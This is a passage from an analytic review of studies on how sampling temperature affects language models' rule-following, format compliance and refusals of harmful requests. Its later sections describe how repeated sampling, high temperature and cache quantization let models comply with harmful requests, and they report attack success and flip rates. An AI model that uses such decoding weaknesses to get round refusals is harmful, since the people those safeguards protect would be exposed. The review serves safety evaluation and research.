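Candussio and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the study says nothing about temperature, and sampling could still produce violations on cards that passed.

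Only the runs with reasoning used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Common implementations also penalize tokens from the prompt, which contained the forbidden words. The penalty may therefore have contributed to the improvement from 72% without reasoning to 97% with it.

### Does naming the word make it more likely?

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent in nine open-weight models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b. They built about 5,000 prompts containing "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and measured the log-probability of X at the end. The models did not generate answers, so the study has no violation rate and did not involve sampling temperature.

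The forbidden word was usually most likely soon after the instruction, and text on the same topic produced a stronger rebound than repetition did. In gpt-oss-20b, the effect was minimal or reversed. Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention component, and found that 15 to 20 of them typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect.

These results probably don show that the instruction backfires. The main measure compares the word's probability shortly after the instruction with its probability after the longest distracting passages, not with its probability without the instruction. A word may be more likely soon after any mention of it, whether or not the sentence forbids it. Rana's comparison with and without the rule is a better test, and it found an increase on only about one prompt in six.

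Evidence from other models is also mixed. According to *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), OpenHermes models brought up a topic marginally more often when told to avoid it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used simple classifiers to detect forbidden concepts in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, even when the answer avoided the word. At the last token of the prompt, the signal peaked in the first few layers and then weakened. The study used greedy decoding, and because it excluded answers that broke the rule, it gives no violation rate either.

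If naming a word does raise its probability, temperature should change the size of the increase. For example, if the instruction doubles the odds of an unlikely word at T = 1, the odds formula implies a fourfold increase at T = 0.5 and a 1.4-fold increase at T = 2. The word would still be much rarer at T = 0.5 than at T = 1, because its odds without the instruction are much lower there.

### Longer texts and larger models

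Large commercial models can avoid a word completely when the task gives them little reason to use it. Holtzman and West (*Can You Keep a Secret?*, 2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a secret word and told them not to mention it or hint at it. They then asked for a short story, sampled at T = 1.0. None of the stories, which averaged about 450 words, contained the secret word.

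A story of that length is roughly 600 tokens. If the chance of a slip were 0.001 at every token, about 45% of stories would contain the word, so the actual chance must have been far lower. This result is compatible with Rana's 44%, because "Paris" is the answer to a question about France's capital, while nothing in a request for a short story makes "violin" likely. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older commercial model, obeyed a single instruction to avoid certain keywords 95% of the time on ordinary prompts, so its failure rate falls between the other two.

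The broader rule against hinting was much harder to follow. When the secret word was "violin", one story described a stringed instrument and its bow. Holtzman and West showed a second model two stories and asked which one had been written with a given secret word. It chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they told the models writing the stories to avoid every association with the word, most chose subjects so distant from it that the second model did worse than chance. A string search would find no violations in any of these stories, so a temperature study of rules about topics would need another measure as well.

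### The missing temperature sweep

Ten searches of arXiv, a preprint server, found no study that tested a forbidden-word rule at several temperatures with everything else fixed. Such a study may exist elsewhere or under a different description. Two related papers varied decoding in other ways. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) asked Mistral-7B to write without a given vowel and compared four sampling methods. *LLM can Achieve Self-Regulation via Hyperparameter Aware Generation* (2024) had models choose their own temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty. In one example at default settings, LLaMA-7B-Chat apologised for using the forbidden words and then used "collection" and "catalogue" again. Since the method can change all four settings together, an improvement over the default wouldn't show which setting was responsible.

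*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tested which word a model gives in response to another at different temperatures, with no words forbidden. Lower temperatures made the responses less varied and more typical of human answers. This matters for forbidden words because rules often forbid the typical answer. The size of the effect depended on the model, and Qwen's answers at T = 2 were more typical than Mistral's at T = 0.3.

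The study closest to a forbidden-word sweep looks at words that influence an answer when they shouldn't. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". They tested 13 models on 109 such prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. For each prompt, they checked whether the answer was closer in meaning to the irrelevant word than an answer to the same prompt without that word.

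In the Llama models, the influence was strongest under greedy decoding and generally weakened as temperature rose. The GPT models showed no clear trend. The Llama result is consistent with low temperature favouring the strongest association, but more incoherent output could also cause a decline at T = 1.5. Incoherent text is about equally unrelated to the word whether or not the prompt contains it, so more of it would push the score towards chance.

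## Temperature sweeps on explicit rules and output formats

Several research groups have run temperature sweeps on rules other than forbidden words, such as keeping a secret or answering with only a number. In most of these sweeps, the model followed the rule less often as the temperature rose. Most exceptions involve rules that the model always followed, or often broke, under greedy decoding.

### Simple rules in a 2023 benchmark

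The earliest of these sweeps is in an appendix to *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduces RuLES, a benchmark of rule-following. The benchmark has 14 short scenarios containing 19 rules. Some rules forbid something, such as repeating a secret key the model has been given, and others require something, such as replying with a set phrase. The 1,695 test cases range from unrelated messages to attempts to trick the model, such as a request for an acrostic poem built on the letters of the key. A short program checks each reply by matching strings, so the test needs no judge model.

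Mu and colleagues ran the sweep on the base version of Llama-2 7B, which isn't trained to follow instructions, with 32 runs of every case at each temperature. The average pass rate fell linearly as the temperature rose, dropping 12.4% between T = 0 and T = 0.9. They don't say whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the pass rate at T = 0. Their main results imply that the model passed about 59% of the cases at T = 0, so its pass rate at T = 0.9 was about 47% if the drop is in percentage points, or 52% if it is relative.

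At T = 0.9, 224 cases passed in all 32 runs, 266 failed in all 32, and the other 1,205 (71%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Under greedy decoding, the model passed about 1,008 cases and failed about 687. Since only 266 cases failed every run at T = 0.9, at least 421 of the greedy failures must have passed at least once with sampling. Likewise, at least 784 of the greedy passes must have failed at least once. Sampling therefore changed results in both directions, as the odds formula predicts, but lowered the average.

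A single run at T = 0.9 would estimate the average well but individual cases poorly. Even if each of the 1,205 mixed cases were a coin toss, the standard error of the average would be only about one percentage point. Under that assumption, two runs would disagree on 36% of all cases. A developer who ran the test once and then tried to fix the failures would work on many cases that would pass if simply run again. Unanimous results are also somewhat uncertain, because a case with a 9% chance of passing fails 32 times in a row about one time in twenty.

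The mixed cases matter even more to someone who can try repeatedly. In 87% of the cases, at least one of the 32 runs at T = 0.9 broke a rule, which is a problem if the rule protects a secret. But 84% also passed at least once. When Mu and colleagues used their checking program to pick the best of 32 replies, the benchmark score rose by about 3.3 points out of 10, though few real applications have such a perfect checker.

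Part of the fall in the average may come from incoherent replies. Of the 1,695 cases, 805 test a prohibition, which incoherent replies would nearly always pass, and 890 test a requirement, which they would nearly always fail. Mu and colleagues didn't publish separate curves for the two kinds of rule, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from coherent replies that broke a rule.

### Several format rules at once

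Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, ran a finer sweep on Phi-4, an open-weight Microsoft model with instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses). They asked the model to turn an arithmetic expression into a short word problem. For example, (A + B) × C might become a story about a bakery that packs its morning and afternoon loaves into boxes. The prompt banned mathematical symbols, required curly braces around every variable and limited the story to two or three sentences. They then gave a model only the story, asked it for the original expression and used algebra software to check whether its answer was equivalent to the original.

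Before the second step, a program checked the format and rejected any story that had a mathematical operator next to a letter or number, lacked a variable, or contained the same phrase three or more times in a row. Such repetition is a form of broken output, so the pass rate reflects both rule-breaking and broken output.

Suau and colleagues tested eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with five random seeds at each. The share of stories that passed the format checks fell from 89.6% to 70.5%, so failures nearly tripled. In the main greedy experiment, about 97% of Phi-4's stories passed the symbol check. Most of its greedy failures were therefore probably missing variables or repeated phrases. The published sweep doesn't break down the additional failures at T = 1.0 by which of the three checks failed.

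The share of expressions recovered correctly fell further, from 35.7% to 13.9%, counting stories that failed the format checks as failed recoveries. Among stories that passed the checks, the share fell from about 40% to 20%. If the format pass rate had stayed at 89.6%, the overall share would still have dropped to about 18%, so most of the decline came from stories that passed the checks but led to the wrong expression. If the temperature also rose for the model that read the stories, some of these errors came from reading the stories rather than writing them.

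Accuracy fell slowly at first, by five points between T = 0 and T = 0.4, and then by almost 17 more by T = 1.0. The odds formula predicts a curve of this shape when the wrong token is much less likely than the right one. In a two-option choice, a token with a 10% chance at T = 1 has only a 0.4% chance at T = 0.4. The straight line in the RuLES sweep suggests that Llama-2 more often gave obeying and disobeying similar probabilities, since even a low temperature can change the outcome when two options are nearly tied.

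### Harder expressions and the length prediction

Phi-4 lost accuracy mainly on complicated expressions. Its accuracy on expressions with five levels of nesting fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while its accuracy on those with two levels stayed between 53% and 63% throughout the sweep. This resembles the prediction that temperature affects longer answers more.

The resemblance isn't exact. All the stories were supposed to be two or three sentences long, so deeper nesting mainly adds operations to convey rather than tokens. In the study's full set, two-level expressions contain two or three operations, and five-level expressions contain five to eight. If raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 reduces the chance of conveying each operation correctly by the same proportion, the drop in accuracy on five-level expressions implies a reduction of about 14% per operation. That would lower accuracy on two-level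 expressions from, say, 60% to 43%.

The observed accuracy never fell that low. Describing one calculation inside another may make each operation more prone to error, in which case the formula for equal and independent risks doesn't apply. Noise could also explain the difference, since the full set has only 15 two-level expressions and each accounts for nearly seven percentage points in any one run. The overall decline is much more certain, because the standard deviation across seeds was less than 1.5 points.

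To separate length from complexity, an experimenter could ask for two-sentence and ten-sentence stories about the same expression.

### Base models and tuned models

In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) tested whether temperature harms sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, more than it harms dense models, which use all of them. Three open-weight models answered 240 arithmetic problems, such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7, with an instruction to output only the final number. Each model answered each problem once under greedy decoding and four times at each of three higher temperatures. Grover used no truncation sampler.

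| Model | Measure | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B (sparse, base) | Number only | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 1% |
| | Correct | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (dense, tuned) | Number only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Correct | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (sparse, tuned) | Number only | 58.8% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 56.7% |
| | Correct | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

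The three models failed in different ways. OLMoE, the base model, added explanations to nearly every answer. Qwen always gave a bare number, so all its failures were wrong arithmetic. Wrong numbers also made up about 57% of Mixtral's failures, and most of the rest involved invented steps or extra text. A higher temperature could therefore affect only the arithmetic in Qwen's answers, but it could also change the text around the numbers in OLMoE's. As the temperature rose, a few of OLMoE's answers became refusals or contained invented steps.

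Grover concludes that instruction tuning, not a sparse or dense architecture, makes a model robust to temperature. But Grover acknowledges that the study included no dense base model, and the one base model it did include also used the fewest parameters per token, so the study can't separate the effects of tuning, architecture and size.

The tasks were also very hard for every model in this set-up, which limits what the accuracy figures can show. No model got more than about 30% right, so there were few correct answers that sampling could turn into wrong ones. OLMoE's decline from 5.8% to 3.8% amounts to about five problems out of 240. The grading may have made the tasks look harder than they were, because the program took the first whole number in each output as the answer. If a model restated the problem before solving it correctly, the program would take "45" as its answer and mark it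 wrong. That could lower the scores of OLMoE and Mixtral, which added text, but not Qwen's.

The format results are more informative, though two of the three models were at an extreme. OLMoE broke the rule every time under greedy decoding, so its violation rate could only fall, and it fell very slightly. Grover also writes that OLMoE never produced a bare number, which contradicts the 1% in the results. Mixtral's drop of about two percentage points at T = 1.0 is within sampling error. Qwen's perfect record is the strongest result. It had no violations in 960 answers at T = 1.0, so its true violation rate on these problems is very probably below about 0.3%.

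Tuning alone doesn't guarantee that kind of stability. Phi-4, also a tuned model, failed the format checks much more often at T = 1.0 than under greedy decoding. According to *XTC* (2026), the tuned Llama 3.3 70B lost 8.8 percentage points at T = 1.15 on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. Qwen was probably more stable than Phi-4 because its task had one rule and an answer of only a few tokens, while Phi-4 had to follow several rules over two or three sentences.

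A much larger model's judgements were similarly stable, though the test measured accuracy, not rule-following. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's median accuracy in assessing the quality of written requirements stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 at five temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Results still varied between runs at low temperatures.

### A best temperature in the middle

Jiang (2025) found a different pattern in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*. Each of the four models tested followed instructions best at an intermediate temperature. The relevant chapter is based on *FollowBench* (2023), a benchmark that starts with a simple request and adds constraints one at a time. For example, a request for five film recommendations becomes a request for Chinese films, then for Chinese films released before 1990. A program or GPT-4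 checks whether the response satisfies each constraint.

This doesn't have to conflict with the falling curves. In FollowBench's main greedy results, eight of the 13 models satisfied every constraint on fewer than half of the instructions, averaged over the five difficulty levels. That leaves many greedy failures that a little randomness could turn into successes. Suppose that 60% of a test set consists of near misses, where the model obeys with probability 0.4 at T = 1, and that it obeys with probability 0.9 on the rest. If each prompt offers only one obedient and one disobedient option, the odds formula gives these pass rates:

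| Prompts | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses (60%) | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| The rest (40%) | 100% | 99% | 90% | 75% |
| All prompts | 40% | 58% | 60% | 57% |

The average rises and then falls even without broken output, and broken output would make the decline at high temperatures steeper. In the RuLES sweep, by contrast, the model already passed more than half of the cases with greedy decoding, and in the Phi-4 sweep it passed the format checks on nine out of ten stories, so sampling had more room to lower the pass rates in both.

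However, a low greedy pass rate doesn't guarantee that sampling will help. Phi-4's stories led to the correct expression only 36% of the time under greedy decoding, and sampling made the result worse. A story can describe the wrong calculation in many ways, so a random alternative to a wrong story is usually wrong too. A moderate temperature should help most when an answer that follows the rule is almost as likely as the greedy one.

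Jiang offers another explanation, that some variability helps a model capture the nuances of complex instructions. The experiment doesn't test this against the simpler explanation, that greedy decoding sometimes picks an answer that breaks the instruction when one that follows it is only slightly less probable. Comparing the same instructions at each temperature would help to settle this. If the simpler explanation is right, the gains should come from instructions where the greedy answer failed and a compliant answer was almost as probable.

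The evidence for the peak is also limited. Jiang's discussion doesn't give the peak's size or the number of samples behind it. With one response to each of FollowBench's 820 instructions, the standard error of a pass rate near 50% is almost two percentage points. If a model performed equally well at five temperatures, its best score would still fall at one of the middle three 60% of the time by chance. Four models agree, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but their errors may be related because they answered the same instructions.

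In programming, *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) reports that success on some small problems rose at intermediate temperatures and fell again at T = 1.0. The study ran each of its 20 problems three times per temperature, so one different outcome changes a problem's success rate by 33 percentage points. These peaks on individual problems are weaker evidence than the similar curves Orly and colleagues obtained with far more samples per question.

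### Comparing the sweeps

In a pilot for a benchmark of instruction understanding, *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) reports that performance fell as temperature rose above zero (greedy decoding). But when the model had grasped the main instruction, it remained about as good at picking out the appropriate ones among the other instructions. This suggests that higher temperature mainly disrupted the model's grasp of the main instruction.

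In the second experiment, Qwen and Llama models had to produce structured lists of survey answers at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The output grammar (a formal description of the permitted format) stayed the same. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that Qwen lost so many answers at high temperature that the planned comparison failed its minimum-count rule for two of the three random seeds. For one of those seeds, the smallest group contained no usable profiles. Analyzing only the surviving answers would have missed this failure.

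| Study | Model | Temperatures | Samples | Measure | Change as temperature rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, base | 0 to 0.9 | 32 per case | Test cases passed | Falls by 12.4% |
| Suau and colleagues | Phi-4 | 0 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | 5 seeds | Stories passing format checks | Falls from 89.6% to 70.5% |
| Grover | OLMoE-7B, base | Greedy, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 1 greedy, 4 at each other setting | Answers with a number only | Rises from 0% to about 1% |
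| Grover | Qwen2.5-3B | Same | Same | Same | Stays at 100% |
| Grover | Mixtral-8x7B | Same | Same | Same | Falls from 58.8% to 56.7% |
| Jiang | Four models | Greedy and higher | Not stated | Constraints satisfied | Best in the middle |
| *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* | Qwen | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3 seeds | Usable survey answers | Many lost at high temperature |

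The sizes of these changes aren't comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty, length and what counts as a pass. For instance, RuLES counts a case as failed if any of up to three replies breaks a rule, while Grover scores single answers. Of these studies, only Grover's sorts failures by type at each temperature. None of the sweeps covers tool calls or moves in a game, where one invalid output can change everything that follows, so applying their results to those tasks would be risky.

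### JSON and newer models

JSON output should be convenient for temperature sweeps, because a program can check it against a schema, a formal description of the required fields and their types. Some of the main studies used only greedy decoding. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) took one greedy output for each schema and notes that more samples might reveal more violations. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also analysed failures under greedy decoding. Of the three open-weight models in that analysis, Qwen-2.5 7B had the lowest error rate, at 18%, so there was ample room for temperature to raise or lower the error rate.

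The best recent models break output formats much less often. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4's output matched the required schema 99.97% of the time, and the median across 21 models was 97.5%. Temperature effects are harder to detect when failures are this rare. With the usual 5% significance and 80% power, an experimenter would need about 900 independent outputs at each temperature to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2.5% to 5%, and about 80,000 to detect a rise from 0.03% to 0.06%.

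Output in a valid format can still contain wrong information. In the same benchmark, between 17% and 31% of individual values were wrong even among models with more than 97% schema compliance. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that forcing small models to match the schema produced more valid output but shifted errors into answers with the right structure and the wrong content. A temperature sweep with enforcement on could therefore show constant format compliance while the values became less accurate. Measuring both compliance and accuracy would reveal this decline.

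Automatic retries can also obscure the effect of temperature. Many applications check the output and, if it fails, send the error message back to the model for another attempt. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, reports first attempts separately because retries happen only after a failure and make up a different share of attempts for each model. In a temperature sweep, more failures on the first attempt would lead to more retries, so the failure rate across all attempts would cover a different mix of prompts at each temperature.

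Users can't set the temperature on five of the nine models in that study, so outside researchers can't run a sweep on them. Researchers can still send the same prompt many times and measure the violation rate and flip rate at the provider's own setting.

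## Refusals measured at several temperatures

Models usually refuse harmful requests because of their training rather than a rule in the prompt, and the refusal often shows in the first few words of the answer. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 has had little effect on the average refusal rate of most tested models, but it has made the same model more likely to refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. Above T = 1, refusal rates start to fall faster.

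### Flips between T = 0 and T = 1

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature, giving 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in all. Larsen used no truncation sampler. The latest version of the paper says the requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections, but the first version named a different dataset.

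A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, as partial (limited help with warnings) or as full compliance. Larsen then calculated a stability index for each prompt, which is the share of its N answers that have the most common label:

stability index = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

A prompt with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 compliant ones scores 14/20, or 0.7. Larsen calls any prompt that scores below 0.8 unstable. The average index over the five seeds fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1.0.

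The flip rate is easier to interpret. In the table, it is the share of prompts whose answers didn't all have the same label.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
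| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

About half of the average rise occurred by T = 0.3. As in the Llama-2 sweep, a change at such a low temperature suggests that many of these prompts were near-ties between refusing and complying, although small chances at each token can also add up over an answer of several hundred tokens.

Larsen reports that temperature has a statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small effect on stability. Kendall's W, which measures the size of the effect, was 0.038. It would be 1 if the order of the four temperatures from most to least stable were the same for every prompt, and 0 if the orders had nothing in common. The effect is small partly because about three-quarters of the prompts got the same label in all 20 runs, so they were equally stable at every temperature. Temperature could still have a large effect on the few borderline prompts.

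### Flips that temperature didn't cause

The flips at T = 0 probably come from rounding on the graphics processors, which can vary when the engine processes many requests together. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 produced identical answers in all five greedy runs on 73% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 18%.

The judge model, which ran at its provider's default temperature, also caused some flips. It gave different labels to five identical greedy answers on nine prompts for Qwen 2.5 and one for Llama 3.1. The judge therefore caused at least 11% of Qwen 2.5's flips at T = 0. This is a minimum because the check works only when the texts match exactly. Subtracting the greedy flip rate gives a rough estimate of how much temperature added at T = 1.0, about 18 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 6 for Qwen 3.

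Many flips also involved partial answers. The average flip rate over all 20 runs drops from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The headline range of 18 to 28% therefore includes many changes between a plain refusal and a partial answer, which many safety benchmarks wouldn't detect.

The remaining flips still matter if someone can repeat a request. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt, 13% of the total, with at least one fully compliant answer in 20. For half of these, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average, so the model complied at least half of the time. Most of the risk thus came from requests that the model answered often rather than from those it nearly always refused.

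### Fewer harmful answers at T = 1.0

Llama 3.1 complied fully in 5.9% of its answers overall but in only 3.0% at T = 1.0, the lowest rate of the four temperatures. The average at the other three must have been about 6.9%. Larsen suggests that sampling at T = 1.0 produced less coherent text that failed to address the harmful request. If so, the lower rate would not mean that the model had become more careful.

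That is plausible, because the decoder could draw from the whole vocabulary and the study did not count broken output separately. Larsen's breakdown by topic suggests another possibility. Copyright requests, such as one for a passage from a book, made up 112 of the 876 prompts, and the compliance rate on them was 45.9%. If that figure describes the same Llama answers, copyright requests account for almost all of the full compliance in the experiment. To reproduce a passage, a model has to keep choosing the right token, and sampling makes a mistake more likely at each step. A judge might label a garbled passage as partial help or a failure.

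Comparing compliance by topic at each temperature would help separate these explanations. If copyright requests account for the whole decline, the result is very weak evidence about requests involving bomb-making or malware. Copyright was also by far the least stable topic, with 89% of its prompts scoring below 0.8, while all 15 prompts about self-harm were stable.

### Stable averages and unstable prompts

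A larger experiment found the same contrast between averages and individual prompts. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They ran each model at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision to test the effect of quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. They collected about 2,000 answers for each of 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature, or 322,000 in total. Six judge models labelled the answers.

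Average attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answered, changed only modestly with temperature, but the flip rate in vulnerable models reached 53.0% at T = 1.0. As on the half-and-half test set, the average can stay steady even when many prompts give mixed results. Flip rates depend on the number of runs and labels, so these models weren't necessarily twice as unstable as Larsen's.

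Prasad and Pal found that quantization and temperature mostly didn't worsen each other's effects, although they had expected that this might happen. Four-bit precision left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safeguards. Its attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Their index of combined damage, which is positive when the two changes together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

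Whether temperature changes the average depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 on several versions of Llama and Mistral models. The Llama versions always had a higher average harmfulness score at T = 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral versions. The Llama result is the opposite of the change in Larsen's compliance rate at T = 1.0, although the two studies used different prompts and measures.

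Other deployment settings can weaken refusals more than temperature does, even with greedy decoding. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the model's cache, the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, without changing its parameters. They measured the share of refusals at full precision that turned into compliance after compression, using greedy decoding in both cases. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%. With an 8-bit format available in the inference engine vLLM, the Qwen model lost 30.3%.

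These results don't contradict Prasad and Pal, who compressed the parameters, not the cache. But the results mean that a temperature sweep should keep the cache format fixed and report it. Otherwise, someone comparing one laboratory's greedy results with another's sampled results could mistake the effect of a compressed cache for an effect of temperature.

### Do greedy tests understate risk?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that tests with one deterministic answer per prompt systematically underestimate the risk from rare but dangerous outputs. They say such outputs appear only when a tester draws many samples and varies the prompts. They add that deterministic decoding makes an attack easier to repeat once someone has found it.

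For rare outputs, the claim follows almost directly from the arithmetic of repeated draws. The flip rates in Larsen and in Prasad and Pal show that many prompts have mixed outcomes. The point about repeated attacks also holds, since a prompt whose greedy answer is harmful should fail every time.

Greedy tests sometimes understate the average rate of harmful answers, but "systematically" is too strong. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, they understated it for the Llama models, but not noticeably for the Mistral models. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 was least likely to comply fully at the highest temperature. Prasad and Pal found only modest changes. Sampling changes results in both directions, and the net effect depends on the prompts.

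Greedy tests can detect weakened safeguards, and Xu and colleagues used them to find very large losses. But these tests can't measure how close each refusal was to failing.

Joshi and colleagues also recommend combining reworded prompts with sampling. Rewording a prompt can change the greedy answer too, so a harmful output that appears after both changes isn't necessarily due to sampling. To find out how much risk a test misses by using greedy decoding, a researcher would have to sample repeatedly with the original wording.

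### Above T = 1

Earlier research on attacks had shown that changing the decoding settings can weaken refusals in open-weight models. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of a model's refusals under greedy decoding remain at higher temperatures, and examines how to preserve them.

Seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters received 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks. The models should have refused 1,300 of these prompts and answered the other 1,350, some of which only look dangerous. Each model responded to every prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times at each of T = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with at most 128 tokens per response. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal. A separate program flagged broken output, which counted neither as a preserved refusal nor as a lost one.

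Of the prompts that models refused under greedy decoding, they still refused an average of 96.8% at T = 1.0, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2.0. The drop from T = 1.5 to T = 2.0 was almost twice as large as the drop from T = 1.0 to T = 1.5. The difference between the two drops was greater for Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 99.1%, 97.9% and 92.2%.

The first two columns of figures below show how often each model refused 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the largest of the three benchmarks. The prompts that Howard and colleagues took from it were plain requests without jailbreaking tricks, despite the benchmark's name. The last two columns cover all the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, and show the share that it failed to refuse at least once in ten samples.

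| Model | Refused, greedy | Refused, T = 2.0 | Lost in any of 10, T = 1.0 | Lost in any of 10, T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
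| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

For five of the seven models, the average refusal rate at T = 2.0 was within three percentage points of the greedy rate. But these averages understate the risk of a very high temperature, because between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts produced a coherent non-refusal when the model had ten attempts.

The averages understate the loss of refusals because sampling also adds some. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% of harmful prompts under greedy decoding and kept about 92% of those refusals at T = 2.0. The kept refusals account for about 68 percentage points of the 71.9% in the table. The other four points came from harmful prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding but sometimes refused when sampled, as the odds formula predicts.

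Much of the any-of-10 risk is also present at T = 1.0, a common default, where the rate averaged 11% across the models, compared with 23% at T = 2.0.

The risk of failing to refuse is concentrated in certain prompts. At T = 2.0, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse in 6.2% of its samples on harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. If every prompt had carried the same risk, the model would have failed to refuse at least once in ten samples on 47% of them. The actual figure was 25%, though it also includes some harmless prompts.

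The any-of-10 rates look worse than they are for two reasons. They include harmless prompts that the model needlessly refused under greedy decoding, and losing those refusals is an improvement. They also count coherent non-refusals that may be harmless, for example if the model offers general information instead of the requested instructions. For one group of 31 prompts, Howard and colleagues report 104 non-refusals in 310 samples at T = 2.0, but only 31 harmful answers.

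A small sample suggests that the judge models may also have erred in the other direction, by missing some lost refusals. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, and their majority verdict matched the judge models' on 45. The judge models classed the other five as refusals, but most of the researchers did not.

### The opening words

With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". To find where in the model this opening arises, Howard and colleagues used the logit lens, which Rana had applied to forbidden words in the same model. "Sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 of 28, the same layers where Rana saw obedient and disobedient answers begin to diverge.

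For all seven models, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. This doesn't show at what point the refusal is determined, because information can be present in the internal state without causing the outcome.

Answers sampled at T = 2.0 often open differently from the greedy answer. On the 91 prompts, 57% of the samples repeated the first four greedy tokens, 19% used a different known refusal opening, and 24% matched no known refusal opening. Howard and colleagues also tracked a feature of the model's internal state that is associated with refusals. It was active at 56% of the first four positions when the sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when the sample used a different refusal opening.

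A different opening usually still leads to a refusal. The next table shows how Qwen2.5-7B responded to harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding.

| Sampled answer | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
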